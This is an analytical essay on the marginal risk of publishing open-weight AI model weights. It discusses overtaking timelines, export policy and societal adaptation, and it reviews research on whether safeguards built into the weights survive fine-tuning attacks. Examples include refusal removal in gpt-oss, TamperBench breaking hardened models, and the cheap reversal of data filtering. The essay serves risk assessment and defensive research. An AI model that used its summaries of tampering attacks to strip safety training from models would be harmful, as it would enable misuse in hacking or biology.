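Suppose again that a published model scores 40, the danger level is 60 and better methods add 8 points a year, so that the model becomes dangerous after 30 months. This time the best alternative starts at 35, and new releases raise it by 15 points a year. It reaches 60 after 25 ÷ 15 years, or 20 months. The old release adds no serious harm, because by the time it becomes dangerous, misusers will have had a dangerous alternative for ten months.

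Now suppose that developers stop publishing new weights after six months. The best alternative is then at 42.5, and from there it gains only the 8 points a year that come from better methods. It takes about 26 months to gain the remaining 17.5 points, so it reaches 60 after about 32 months in all. In this case, the old release brings the danger forward by about two months. The table shows how this figure depends on when developers stop publishing.

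| New releases stop | Best alternative reaches 60 after | The old release brings the danger forward by |
|---|---|---|
| On release day | 37.5 months | 7.5 months |
| After 3 months | 34.9 months | 4.9 months |
| After 6 months | 32.3 months | 2.3 months |
| After 9 months | 29.6 months | Nothing |
| Never | 20 months | Nothing |

After a halt, both models improve at the same rate, so the one that is ahead keeps its lead. Each point of that lead brings the danger forward by 1.5 months. The last strong release before a halt therefore matters most. If that release led the alternative by 15 points, it would bring the danger forward by 22.5 months, compared with 7.5 months for a 5-point lead.

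The difference could be permanent. Suppose better methods can never add more than 22 points to any model, and the halt comes on release day. The published model ends at 62 and the alternative at 57, so serious harm becomes feasible only because of that release.

Governments and companies also have most reason to stop publishing when open models begin to look dangerous, so the last models released may already be close to the danger level. In the example, the best open model scores 55 in month 16. If a government stopped all releases then, better methods would still raise that model's score to 60 within seven and a half months. The halt would have delayed the danger by only three and a half months. The delay could be shorter still if closed models kept improving, because people could use them to train the old weights further and to write better scaffolds for them.

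### How quickly open models replace one another

Developers have so far kept releasing new open models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models trail closed ones, using an index of general ability that allows comparisons over time. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between the first public availability of a closed model that scored at least as well and the release of the open model's weights. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 days for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

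In early December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows daily until a better open model appears. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

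Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on its index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests may measure the lag more accurately.

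A model's rank also depends on the index. When Kimi K3.1 Pro became available through Moonshot's own service in October, it scored 55 on another index from the company whose data Raschka used. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this score put it ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. On Raschka's index, it was level with Fable 5.1.

In hacking, open models are further behind closed ones than Raschka found for general ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry ranked Z.AI's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI had tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. But AISI warned that these results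 did not show whether open models would also match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

At least one model soon came close. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete, working attacks on software without human help. Only five months earlier, their employer, Anthropic, had announced Mythos Preview as the first model with this ability. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.3, but Barry's ranking also supports the view that the model is unusually good at hacking.

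These lags measure how long open models take to match closed ones. The overtaking argument depends instead on how long newer open models take to surpass older ones, which also seems to be only months. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published the weights of its stronger successor in November. GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model for hacking that AISI had tested by the summer, and GLM-5.3 had replaced it by the autumn.

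This makes OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, look much less important as a hacking risk. Later methods may well get better results from it than OpenAI did, but a criminal who can run GLM-5.3 has little reason to try. The same conclusion about biology would need separate evidence. A newer model may be better at programming but no better at helping to grow a virus, and AISI says its hacking results cannot support conclusions about other abilities.

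### Whether developers are likely to stop

Chinese companies have published many of the strongest open-weight models, so a policy change in Beijing could have nearly the same effect as the halt in the example. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source. According to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, Reuters had reported nine days earlier that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release.

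On 16 October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access to models through an API. Chinese companies could therefore still sell foreigners access to a model while keeping its weights in China. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a sign that China may be moving away from its long support for open-weight models.

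China's draft export rules exempt technologies that are already public through open source or academic papers, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). If the final rules stop new releases, the strongest models already published will remain available, and fewer new ones will surpass them. Companies that expect such rules also have a reason to publish sooner.

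A complete halt seems unlikely. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to let companies freely publish models with basic abilities, to review the security of leading ones and to keep the most sensitive for domestic use. They also say that open weights benefit China by partly making up for its shortage of computing power and by giving Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. But this tiered system could stop the releases that would overtake the strongest existing models, and a steady supply of weaker models would not raise B.

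Developers show little sign so far of releasing less. Tech Policy Press argued in August that Beijing must not have considered DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, because it could have stopped their release. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights while the ministry was still collecting comments on its draft. On 1 December, Amazon published Ergo, now the best American open-weight model.

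Ergo gives a rough idea of what would happen if only Chinese companies stopped publishing weights. It scored 323 on the index Raschka used, about three months behind Kimi, which scored 337. If American companies kept publishing at the same pace, they might overtake Kimi within several months, and a Chinese halt would delay this but not prevent it. That would no longer hold if the United States also restricted releases, or if American companies decided that publishing weights was no longer profitable.

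### How small steps add up

When newer models keep coming out, each developer can truthfully say that its own release changes very little. But each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one, so many small steps can lead to a model that nobody would have published in one step.

In OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues emphasised "differential harm", the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technologies, more than in earlier OpenAI releases because a developer can do so little after publishing weights. On one biology test, their specially trained version of gpt-oss was about level with Moonshot's Kimi K2. It was slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model at finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures, and clearly ahead of all three open-weight competitors on unpublished ones. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release added little.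 The next developer could compare its model with gpt-oss, find another small difference and reach the same conclusion.

In the worked example, suppose a slightly better open model appears every month, so that the best alternative gains 1.25 points a month, or 15 a year. If one developer withholds its model, another publishes a better one a month later, so withholding a single model delays the danger by at most a month, and for nearly all models not at all. But if every developer had stopped publishing on the first day, the original model would have become dangerous only after 30 months. Together, the later releases bring the danger forward by ten months, which judging each release separately can hide, because almost none of them makes any difference alone.

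The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Tse and colleagues cite, states that the benefits of openness may outweigh the additional risk of publishing weights. Even if that is true of each release taken separately, the combined risk of the whole series could still outweigh its benefits. Judging releases one at a time can also understate the combined benefits of open weights.

A fixed limit can cap the total increase in capability across a series of releases. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with its own High capability level, which does not change when a competitor publishes a stronger model. Successive releases can approach such a limit, but a developer that respects it cannot justify crossing it by pointing to the previous model. The developer still has to leave a margin below the limit, because later methods may make a released model more capable.

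The answer also depends on who is deciding. If Moonshot had withheld Kimi K3.1 Pro, misusers would still have had GLM-5.3 and whatever other companies published next. The Chinese government can decide for Moonshot, Z.AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek together, so if it blocked releases, there would be far fewer strong open models. A government can therefore reasonably conclude that a rule for all the companies would achieve a great deal, even if each company reasonably thinks that its own restraint would achieve nothing.

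A single release can have a larger effect than this accounting suggests, because developers build on one another's work. DeepSeek made its smaller reasoning models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models, and a strong open release may also push competitors to publish sooner. B should therefore leave out any progress that the release made possible.

Suppose that without the original model, the best alternative would have gained 10 points a year instead of 15. It would then have reached 60 after 30 months instead of 20. The release has therefore brought the danger forward by ten months, even though another developer made the first dangerous model. A developer that only watched competitors pass its model would wrongly conclude that its release had done no harm.

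### The model a small group can afford

An older open-weight model can remain useful to people who cannot run the best one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to CNAS. If each takes up half a byte, which requires heavy compression, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes and have to be spread over many specialised chips. At the same compression, the older gpt-oss-120b takes about 60 gigabytes and fits on one high-end chip. A group with a single machine might therefore keep using it long after larger models have surpassed it.

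Fine-tuning usually takes much more memory than running a model, so it widens the gap in hardware needs between small old models and large new ones. If an ability appears only after fine-tuning, a poorly funded group may be able to bring it out in a small old model but not in a large new one. The old model loses this advantage once a better-equipped team shares a fine-tuned version of the new one.

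Newer models also overtake small ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the performance of the best AI within a year. A group limited to one computer therefore gets better alternatives too, though later than a rich one. This depends on developers continuing to publish small models. If they released only very large ones, an old small model could remain important to poorly funded groups even as the best open models improved.

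People who don't mind using someone else's computers can avoid much of the problem by renting. AISI compared the cost of simulated network attacks in which a model processed 100 million tokens. At advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far in the attack than GLM-5.2, but a weaker model at a small fraction of the price may be more dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to attack thousands of targets.

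Many criminals can afford to use even the strongest open model for hacking. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Someone planning a biological attack would need little computing power, so they could probably also afford to run a large model on rented computers. They may still prefer an old model on a private machine, because a cloud company can keep records and cut off a customer.

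Cost is therefore a reason to calculate B separately for different kinds of misusers. Suppose that a well-funded group can run any open model, and its best alternative reaches 60 after 20 months. A small group can run only models that fit on one machine. Its best alternative starts at 35 and gains 8 points a year, so it reaches 60 after 37.5 months. If the published model also fits on that machine and becomes dangerous after 30 months, it adds nothing to what the well-funded group can do, but it gives the small group a dangerous model 7.5 months sooner than its best alternative would.

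## Can protection be built into the weights and last?

Users can switch off a separate filter, so a developer that publishes a model's weights can try to build protection into the weights themselves. Users can still train the model further, and the protection is useful only as long as it survives their changes.

### Refusals leave the knowledge in place

Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. This changes how a model answers, but most of the information it has learned stays in the weights. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to almost zero, while its score on doctoral-level science questions stayed about the same.

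The same is true of other models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tried nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama 3 that researchers had hardened against tampering. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that complies but has lost its abilities is of little use to a criminal. All 21 models, including the hardened ones, scored above 0.74 after at least one attack.

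### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after pre-training, which they call unlearning. Others try to make a safeguard survive further training. To do this, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated attacks during training and adjusted the weights until the attacks stopped working. They then tested the model with up to 26 attacks and reported that the safeguard withstood hundreds of steps of further training, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. They assumed no attacker would spend a large fraction of what the original training cost, because someone with that much money could build an unprotected model instead.

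Their safeguard did less well when other people tested it. Two later teams found that it held up poorly against further training and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. The five hardened models that Hossain and colleagues broke also included one protected this way.

Casper and colleagues describe the same pattern across the field. Inventors often report that their defences withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but even the best last only several hundred steps when other people attack them. A step usually covers several examples, so the gap is smaller than these figures suggest, but outside testers have repeatedly overturned the inventors' claims. One reason is that inventors train their models against a narrow range of attacks, while an attacker can choose any method.

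### Leaving the knowledge out

A model cannot be made to reveal what it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pre-training several models, each with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from a full collection of text, and the others from versions without the biology most relevant to weapons.

To filter the text, the researchers compiled a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on the relevant subjects. A program then flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms. The strictest version of the filter removed everything flagged, which was 8 to 9 percent of the documents. In another version, a small language model checked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Running this two-stage filter took less than 1 percent as much computation as training the model.

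O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on expert-level biology that is harmless in itself but overlaps with what a weapon-maker would need to know. Each question had four options, so guessing should give 25 percent, but always choosing the longest answer gave 46 percent. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also made a harder version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on this version. Filtering worked less well on ordinary multiple-choice questions, though the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one. Filtering made no noticeable difference on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge of other subjects.

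The filtered models also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times what safeguards added after pre-training could withstand. Training on harmless encyclopedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid one of the best of those safeguards.

However, 305 million tokens is about 0.06 percent of the 550 billion that the models were trained on. According to Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, reversing the protection would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more, but they think finding the text will be harder. The harmless stand-in material and its test questions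 cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material should be harder to get.

The models were also weak. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered one got about half the questions right on the original test, and did not train them to reason or follow instructions. A stronger model might learn more from whatever the filter missed.

Filtering training text seems to work for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of that text. It works less well for general tendencies, such as producing abuse or agreeing to harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text did not consistently resist tampering better than models trained on unfiltered text.

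### Why filtering seemed to do little for gpt-oss

OpenAI also limited the biology that gpt-oss learned by filtering out hazardous material and cutting several biology-related datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that performs about as well on general tests but whose biology data had not been cut in this way. They expected o4-mini to do better in biology once both models had stopped refusing, but gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict.

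This does not necessarily contradict O'Brien and colleagues. The same fact usually appears in many training documents, so removing half of them may leave a model plenty to learn from. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to keep virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language out of models with 800 million weights. They labelled only half of the training data, so the filter missed about half of the material it was meant to remove. The filtered models still learned these subjects about as well as an unfiltered model did after 85 percent of its training.

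The tests also differed. O'Brien and colleagues mostly measured whether a model knew particular facts, while OpenAI's biology tests also covered planning and finding mistakes in experiments. gpt-oss is far larger than the models O'Brien and colleagues tested, and its extensive training in reasoning may have made up for some missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues also compared models that differed only in their training text, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini are different products. If gpt-oss would otherwise have been unusually good at biology, the comparison with o4-mini could have missed an effect of the cut in its training data.

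Wallace and colleagues found that halving the biology data made little difference, and they infer that an attacker may not gain much by putting it back. This is reassuring only if what the model already knows about biology is not dangerous.

Roland and colleagues also propose a method that works better when labels are incomplete. During pre-training, it steers knowledge of each sensitive subject into its own small part of the network, which the developer can delete before publishing. With half the data labelled, the remaining model had about as much knowledge of the deleted subjects as an unfiltered model had after 60 percent of its training, instead of 85 percent. A developer could publish the reduced model and keep the full one for vetted researchers, without paying to train two models.

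### Does filtering work better in larger models?

The experiments so far suggest that filtering holds back larger models more than smaller ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used ordinary medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents let them keep more of the neighbouring biology. Their largest model filtered this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one thirtieth. The filtered models often wrote nonsense when asked about health, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

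Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion weights. They suggest that small models learn mostly general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more about specific subjects. A filter therefore takes more away from a large model.

It is less clear whether the protection also becomes harder to undo. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less further training to recover, as a share of their original training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) got a more hopeful result by adding a second protection. They filtered out medical documents, then regularly interrupted pre-training to train the model to predict such documents badly. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

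| Weights in the model | Documents filtered | Words filtered | Documents filtered, then unlearning | Documents filtered, with suppression during pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression made the knowledge about 20 times harder to restore than filtering documents alone did, while unlearning added very little at any size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about fifteen or twenty books' worth of text. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack well beyond that point, the suppressed model was no worse at medical questions than one with filtered words.

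These models are all far smaller than the strongest open-weight ones. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models O'Brien and colleagues trained. If the trend continues, filtering would hold such a model back a great deal. But a larger model may also learn more from the few dangerous documents a filter misses.

### Models that design proteins and genomes

Some biological models learn from the sequences of proteins or genomes instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them to predict what a mutation will do or to design new molecules. Developers usually publish the weights, and several have left virus sequences out of the training data to make misuse harder.

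Maiwald and colleagues tested this protection on protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and barely affected their work on others. The effect grew with model size, as it did in language models. But further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. The cost rose with size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models. These tests measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, but they don't show whether it could help someone cause harm.

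The protection failed so easily partly because the data the filter removed are public. Even training the filtered model on related data that the filter had let through closed 63 percent of the gap to the original unfiltered model on one test, though the same training also improved the unfiltered model.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) examines Evo 2, a genome model whose developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Training it on some of these viruses improved its predictions for closely related species in less than an hour of one chip's time. Much longer training improved predictions for more distant relatives only modestly in one case and not significantly in another. Even before this further training, Evo 2's internal activity contained useful information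 about viral mutations. A model can therefore use what it has already learned to fill small gaps in its knowledge more easily than large ones.

### How each protection ages

A protection has to last until the release would no longer add danger, and withstand methods that nobody has invented yet. In the earlier worked example, a protection that took 8 points off the model's score was enough if it lasted 36 months, because by then misusers had a dangerous alternative. If somebody removes it at month 24, the score rises from 48 to 56 and reaches the danger level of 60 at month 30, as if the model had never been protected. If the protection lasts until month 33, the score then rises from 54 to 62, and the release adds danger for three months instead of six.

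The first person to remove a protection can end it for everyone by uploading the altered weights. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A developer should therefore ask how long a protection will withstand the most capable person willing to share the result, rather than a typical user.

The protection from refusal training and unlearning weakens over time, because most of the knowledge is still in the weights and one better method of reaching it may be enough to recover it. Testing can show that today's attacks fail, but it gives little evidence about attacks developed two years later. The record so far is discouraging even over short periods, because outside researchers have broken these defences with methods that already existed.

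Thorough filtering should last longer. Comparisons of old models before and after later training suggest that new methods improve reasoning much more than they add facts. Somebody still has to supply the missing information, whatever the training method, although better methods can reduce how much text is needed and a stronger model can help to find, organise or write it. Cheaper computing will hardly matter, because computing is already a small part of the cost.

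How long filtering protects a model therefore depends mainly on how hard the information is to obtain. Public databases already hold the viral proteins, so filtering a protein model protects it only briefly. Practical laboratory knowledge that few people have written down might stay hard to obtain for years, unless a stronger model has learned it and will output it.

If that stronger model is open-weight, a misuser can use it directly, so restoring the knowledge in the filtered model adds little danger. Filtering is therefore most useful while only well-guarded hosted models contain the knowledge. One developer who publishes a strong unfiltered model can undo much of the benefit of everyone else's filtering.

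Hacking is harder to protect against in this way. Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attack is to defence in computer security. Much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming, which no developer would want to remove. A model can also learn to hack through reinforcement learning, so an attacker may not need much text.

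### Could search and reasoning replace what is missing?

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about research papers and gave the models each paper's abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts how a model processes dangerous subjects stopped them from using the abstracts, but no combination of protections held when the researchers both trained a model further and gave it the information.

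Real research is harder than this test, because the user or the model first has to find the right paper and recognise that it matters. Human experts search their own subject better than beginners do, and Casper and colleagues expect the same may be true of models. They knew of no direct test of whether a large model without knowledge of a subject can use a search tool to match one with that knowledge.

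O'Brien and colleagues add that a model may offer little extra help when a search tool can easily find the dangerous information, because a person can use the same tool without the model. This argument is convincing for a single fact on a web page, but less so for a problem that requires reading hundreds of papers and working out which apply, where a good reasoning model could save a beginner years of study. In OpenAI's earlier work, web browsing substantially improved its models' scores on biology tests, but those models had not been thoroughly filtered.

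A model that understands the biology left in its training data may be able to infer some of what the filter removed. It cannot infer the result of an experiment that depends on unpredictable details. No one knows how much of the knowledge needed for a weapon can be inferred, and tests based on short factual questions do not measure this.

O'Brien and colleagues published both their filtered and unfiltered models, so researchers could measure how long this protection lasts. Each year, they could give both models the newest reasoning training and search tools and see whether the gap between them had narrowed. The models are too small to settle the question for the strongest releases, but if the gap closed within a year or two, that would be a clear warning against relying on filtering for longer than that.

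## Can society adapt in time, and does a harmless period show that a release was safe?

Society can make a model's abilities less useful to misusers even if every protection in its weights fails. In the worked example's notation, the question is whether defences can raise D(t) faster than better methods raise C(t).

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) observe that society typically adapts to the risks of a new technology over time. They call for more effort on adaptation to complement controls on what AI systems can do. Once a model's weights are public, society has to rely mainly on adaptation to manage the risks.

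### How much time there is to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner explains why society has some time to adapt. A new ability usually appears first in an expensive model that one company controls. The cost of matching that model then falls quickly, until many people can have the same ability. Toner calls the time before that an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare. The buffer begins as soon as somebody can clearly forecast the ability, which may be before any model has it.

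Toner offers this as an alternative to the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. A government can watch the few computing clusters that can train the most advanced models. But an ability that lets a novice attack a power grid is still dangerous once a laptop can run a model that has it. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear controls can rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium. Even so, they have required decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

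Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying wide access, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Suppose a defence takes 18 months to build and open models match closed ones after six months. Society is then exposed for 12 months. If a forecast gives six months' warning before the first closed model has the ability, and developers of open models wait an extra six months before publishing, defenders get the full 18 months. Toner supports this kind of delay and sees value in the strongest new models starting out private.

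The extra time helps only if people use it. To prepare for hacking, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software before attackers have equivalents, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack.

The buffer can be much shorter when an ability comes from a new method instead of a new model. Toner acknowledges that new techniques might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Developers of open models have to train and publish a new model, but people can apply an inexpensive new method to weights they already have, as they did with long reasoning within months of o1's introduction. If outsiders discover the next method themselves, defenders may get no warning from closed models.

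In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. If open models trail closed ones in biology by about as much as they do in general ability, that buffer may already have ended. Toner does not promise that buffers will be long enough, and is pessimistic about avoiding catastrophe if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. The argument covers only misuse, because society has much less experience with machines that might escape human control.

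### Whether open weights help defenders more than attackers

Open weights may help society adapt. Tse and colleagues argue that defenders can adapt open models and run them on their own machines to look for flaws and respond to attacks, which makes them faster and less dependent on a few companies. Hugging Face did this when it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July 2026 break-in. One incident cannot show whether defenders gain more than attackers overall, but there are reasons to expect that they do in some cases.

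A software company can use the same weights that attackers will use to search its own code for flaws, and repair whatever the model finds. It can do this before releasing a product, when attackers may not have the code yet. Each repair protects against every attacker who would have used that flaw. However, the company has to repeat the search whenever somebody develops a better scaffold or training method, because C rises for both sides.

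After finding a flaw, defenders also have to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and get users to install it, while an attacker may need only one unfixed flaw. If AI speeds up the search for flaws but not the repairs, D can fall.

### Software can be repaired, but not everywhere

Software makers can repair a flaw after they learn of it, and attacks that rely on it then stop working on every machine that has the repair. As a result, the known attacks that an unchanging model can carry out become less useful over time. An emergency in October 2026 showed how well this process can work and where it falls short.

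The programming language PHP runs about 70 percent of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, had been in the language for more than a decade. Researchers had found several worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so they stayed in place. In 2026 the security firm Calif developed working attacks with some help from AI. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers had known of the problem before it became public.

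The PHP bugs resemble a latent capability in a model. People judged them harmless based on the methods available in 2024, but better methods made them dangerous two years later. Unlike developers who have published a model's weights, PHP's maintainers could still repair the software.

Calif reported its findings privately to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. The largest web hosts received fixes over several months before the foundation published them on 21 October. This small adaptation buffer mostly worked. Whittaker had expected a wave of mass hacking, but none came at first. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported the same in late October.

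The flaws did not stay completely secret, though. Attackers first tried to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the public fixes, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Whittaker suggests that a few highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

Defenders were also lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. In the second week, the security commentator Adrian Sanabria had seen attacks on decoy servers but no evidence of real breaches, and none of the publicly available attack programs seemed to work. Calif and another firm apparently had working programs but did not release them. The situation may have worsened after that, since by 4 November Ferreira reported that a new attack combining flaws "ravages servers". In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm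 had been justified.

Many machines will stay vulnerable for a long time. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists no official fix for PHP 8.1 or earlier versions. Sanabria adds that PHP also runs in old home routers, storage devices and office equipment, though the risk is low if strangers cannot reach them over a network. Repairs also depend on people, and Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation is receiving more bug reports with about the same number of contributors.

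Attackers can study a public fix to work out what flaw it repairs. When WordPress, a popular system for building websites, fixed a critical flaw on 17 July 2026, attackers began probing for it within hours, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). Wordfence, which sells protection for WordPress sites, protected its paying customers the same day but scheduled its free users to get the same protection a month later. Strong open models can make it harder for defenders to act before attackers do, as the Firefox attacks built with GLM-5.3 show.

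The danger level in hacking therefore depends on the target. A model may be useless against a large web host that received the fix early but still dangerous to a small clinic whose server nobody maintains. The PHP case also provides little evidence about open weights because, as The Next Web reported in October, the researchers used models from OpenAI and Google, whose leading models are closed.

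### Biology changes more slowly

Immune systems cannot be updated remotely, as software can. When a new virus appears, scientists have to detect it and develop a vaccine, manufacturers have to produce enough doses, and people have to agree to take them. Researchers published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and in December Britain authorised a vaccine that had been through large trials. This was exceptionally fast, but more than a million people had already died.

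Other defences can be ready before an attack. Toner proposes these:

- Suppliers could screen orders for DNA and other key materials, which would make a weapon harder to build.
- Governments could expand disease monitoring, so that they notice an outbreak sooner.
- They could stockpile protective equipment to slow the spread.
- Researchers could develop vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens, and manufacturers could prepare to produce them quickly.

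Toner is not a biosecurity expert and presents the list as a sketch. A proposal doesn't raise D until somebody carries it out. Screening works only if an attacker cannot order from a supplier that does not screen. Political support can also disappear. Toner models the screening proposal on rules in President Biden's AI order, which President Trump later rescinded.

Defences that work against many threats are especially useful when nobody knows which abilities later methods will bring out in a released model. A vaccine against one virus is little help if the model's hidden ability involves another. Protective equipment and broad disease monitoring may help against either virus, so governments do not need to predict the ability exactly.

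Later methods have improved reasoning more than knowledge, which suggests that C rises more slowly in biology than in hacking. But D probably rises more slowly there too. Suppose a model starts 20 points below the danger level in both fields. In hacking, C rises by 20 points a year and D by 12, so the gap shrinks by 8 points a year and closes after two and a half years. In biology, C rises by 6 points a year and D by 1, so the gap closes after four years. The model still becomes dangerous in biology, even though its abilities grow more slowly there, and society then needs much longer to respond than it does in hacking.

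### What is known about misuse so far

If published models had already caused great harm, we would have less need to guess about their hidden abilities. In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, written for the United Nations disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Lopez Conte (2026) warns that risks are growing as open AI spreads among malicious non-state groups, and that policy has not kept pace.

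*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports that a tracker run by Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation Hadley leads, lists more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. They involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The total does not separate open models from closed ones, and some of the attacks might have succeeded without AI, so the count does not measure how much harm open release has added.

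Any such record may undercount cases involving open models, because developers cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. Hadley also calls arrests and prosecutions a "lagging indicator", because they concern conduct from months or years earlier and include only cases that led to charges. There might be few cases involving a model released last year only because investigations are still under way.

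Terrorists may also be slow to find effective uses for AI. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke studied how the Islamic State and its supporters use it. They conclude that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but makes likelier ones, such as propaganda and planning, only moderately more severe, though small gains in efficiency can add up. Hadley mostly agrees with sceptics who point out that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to obtain. But an open model running on a private computer can be all of these.

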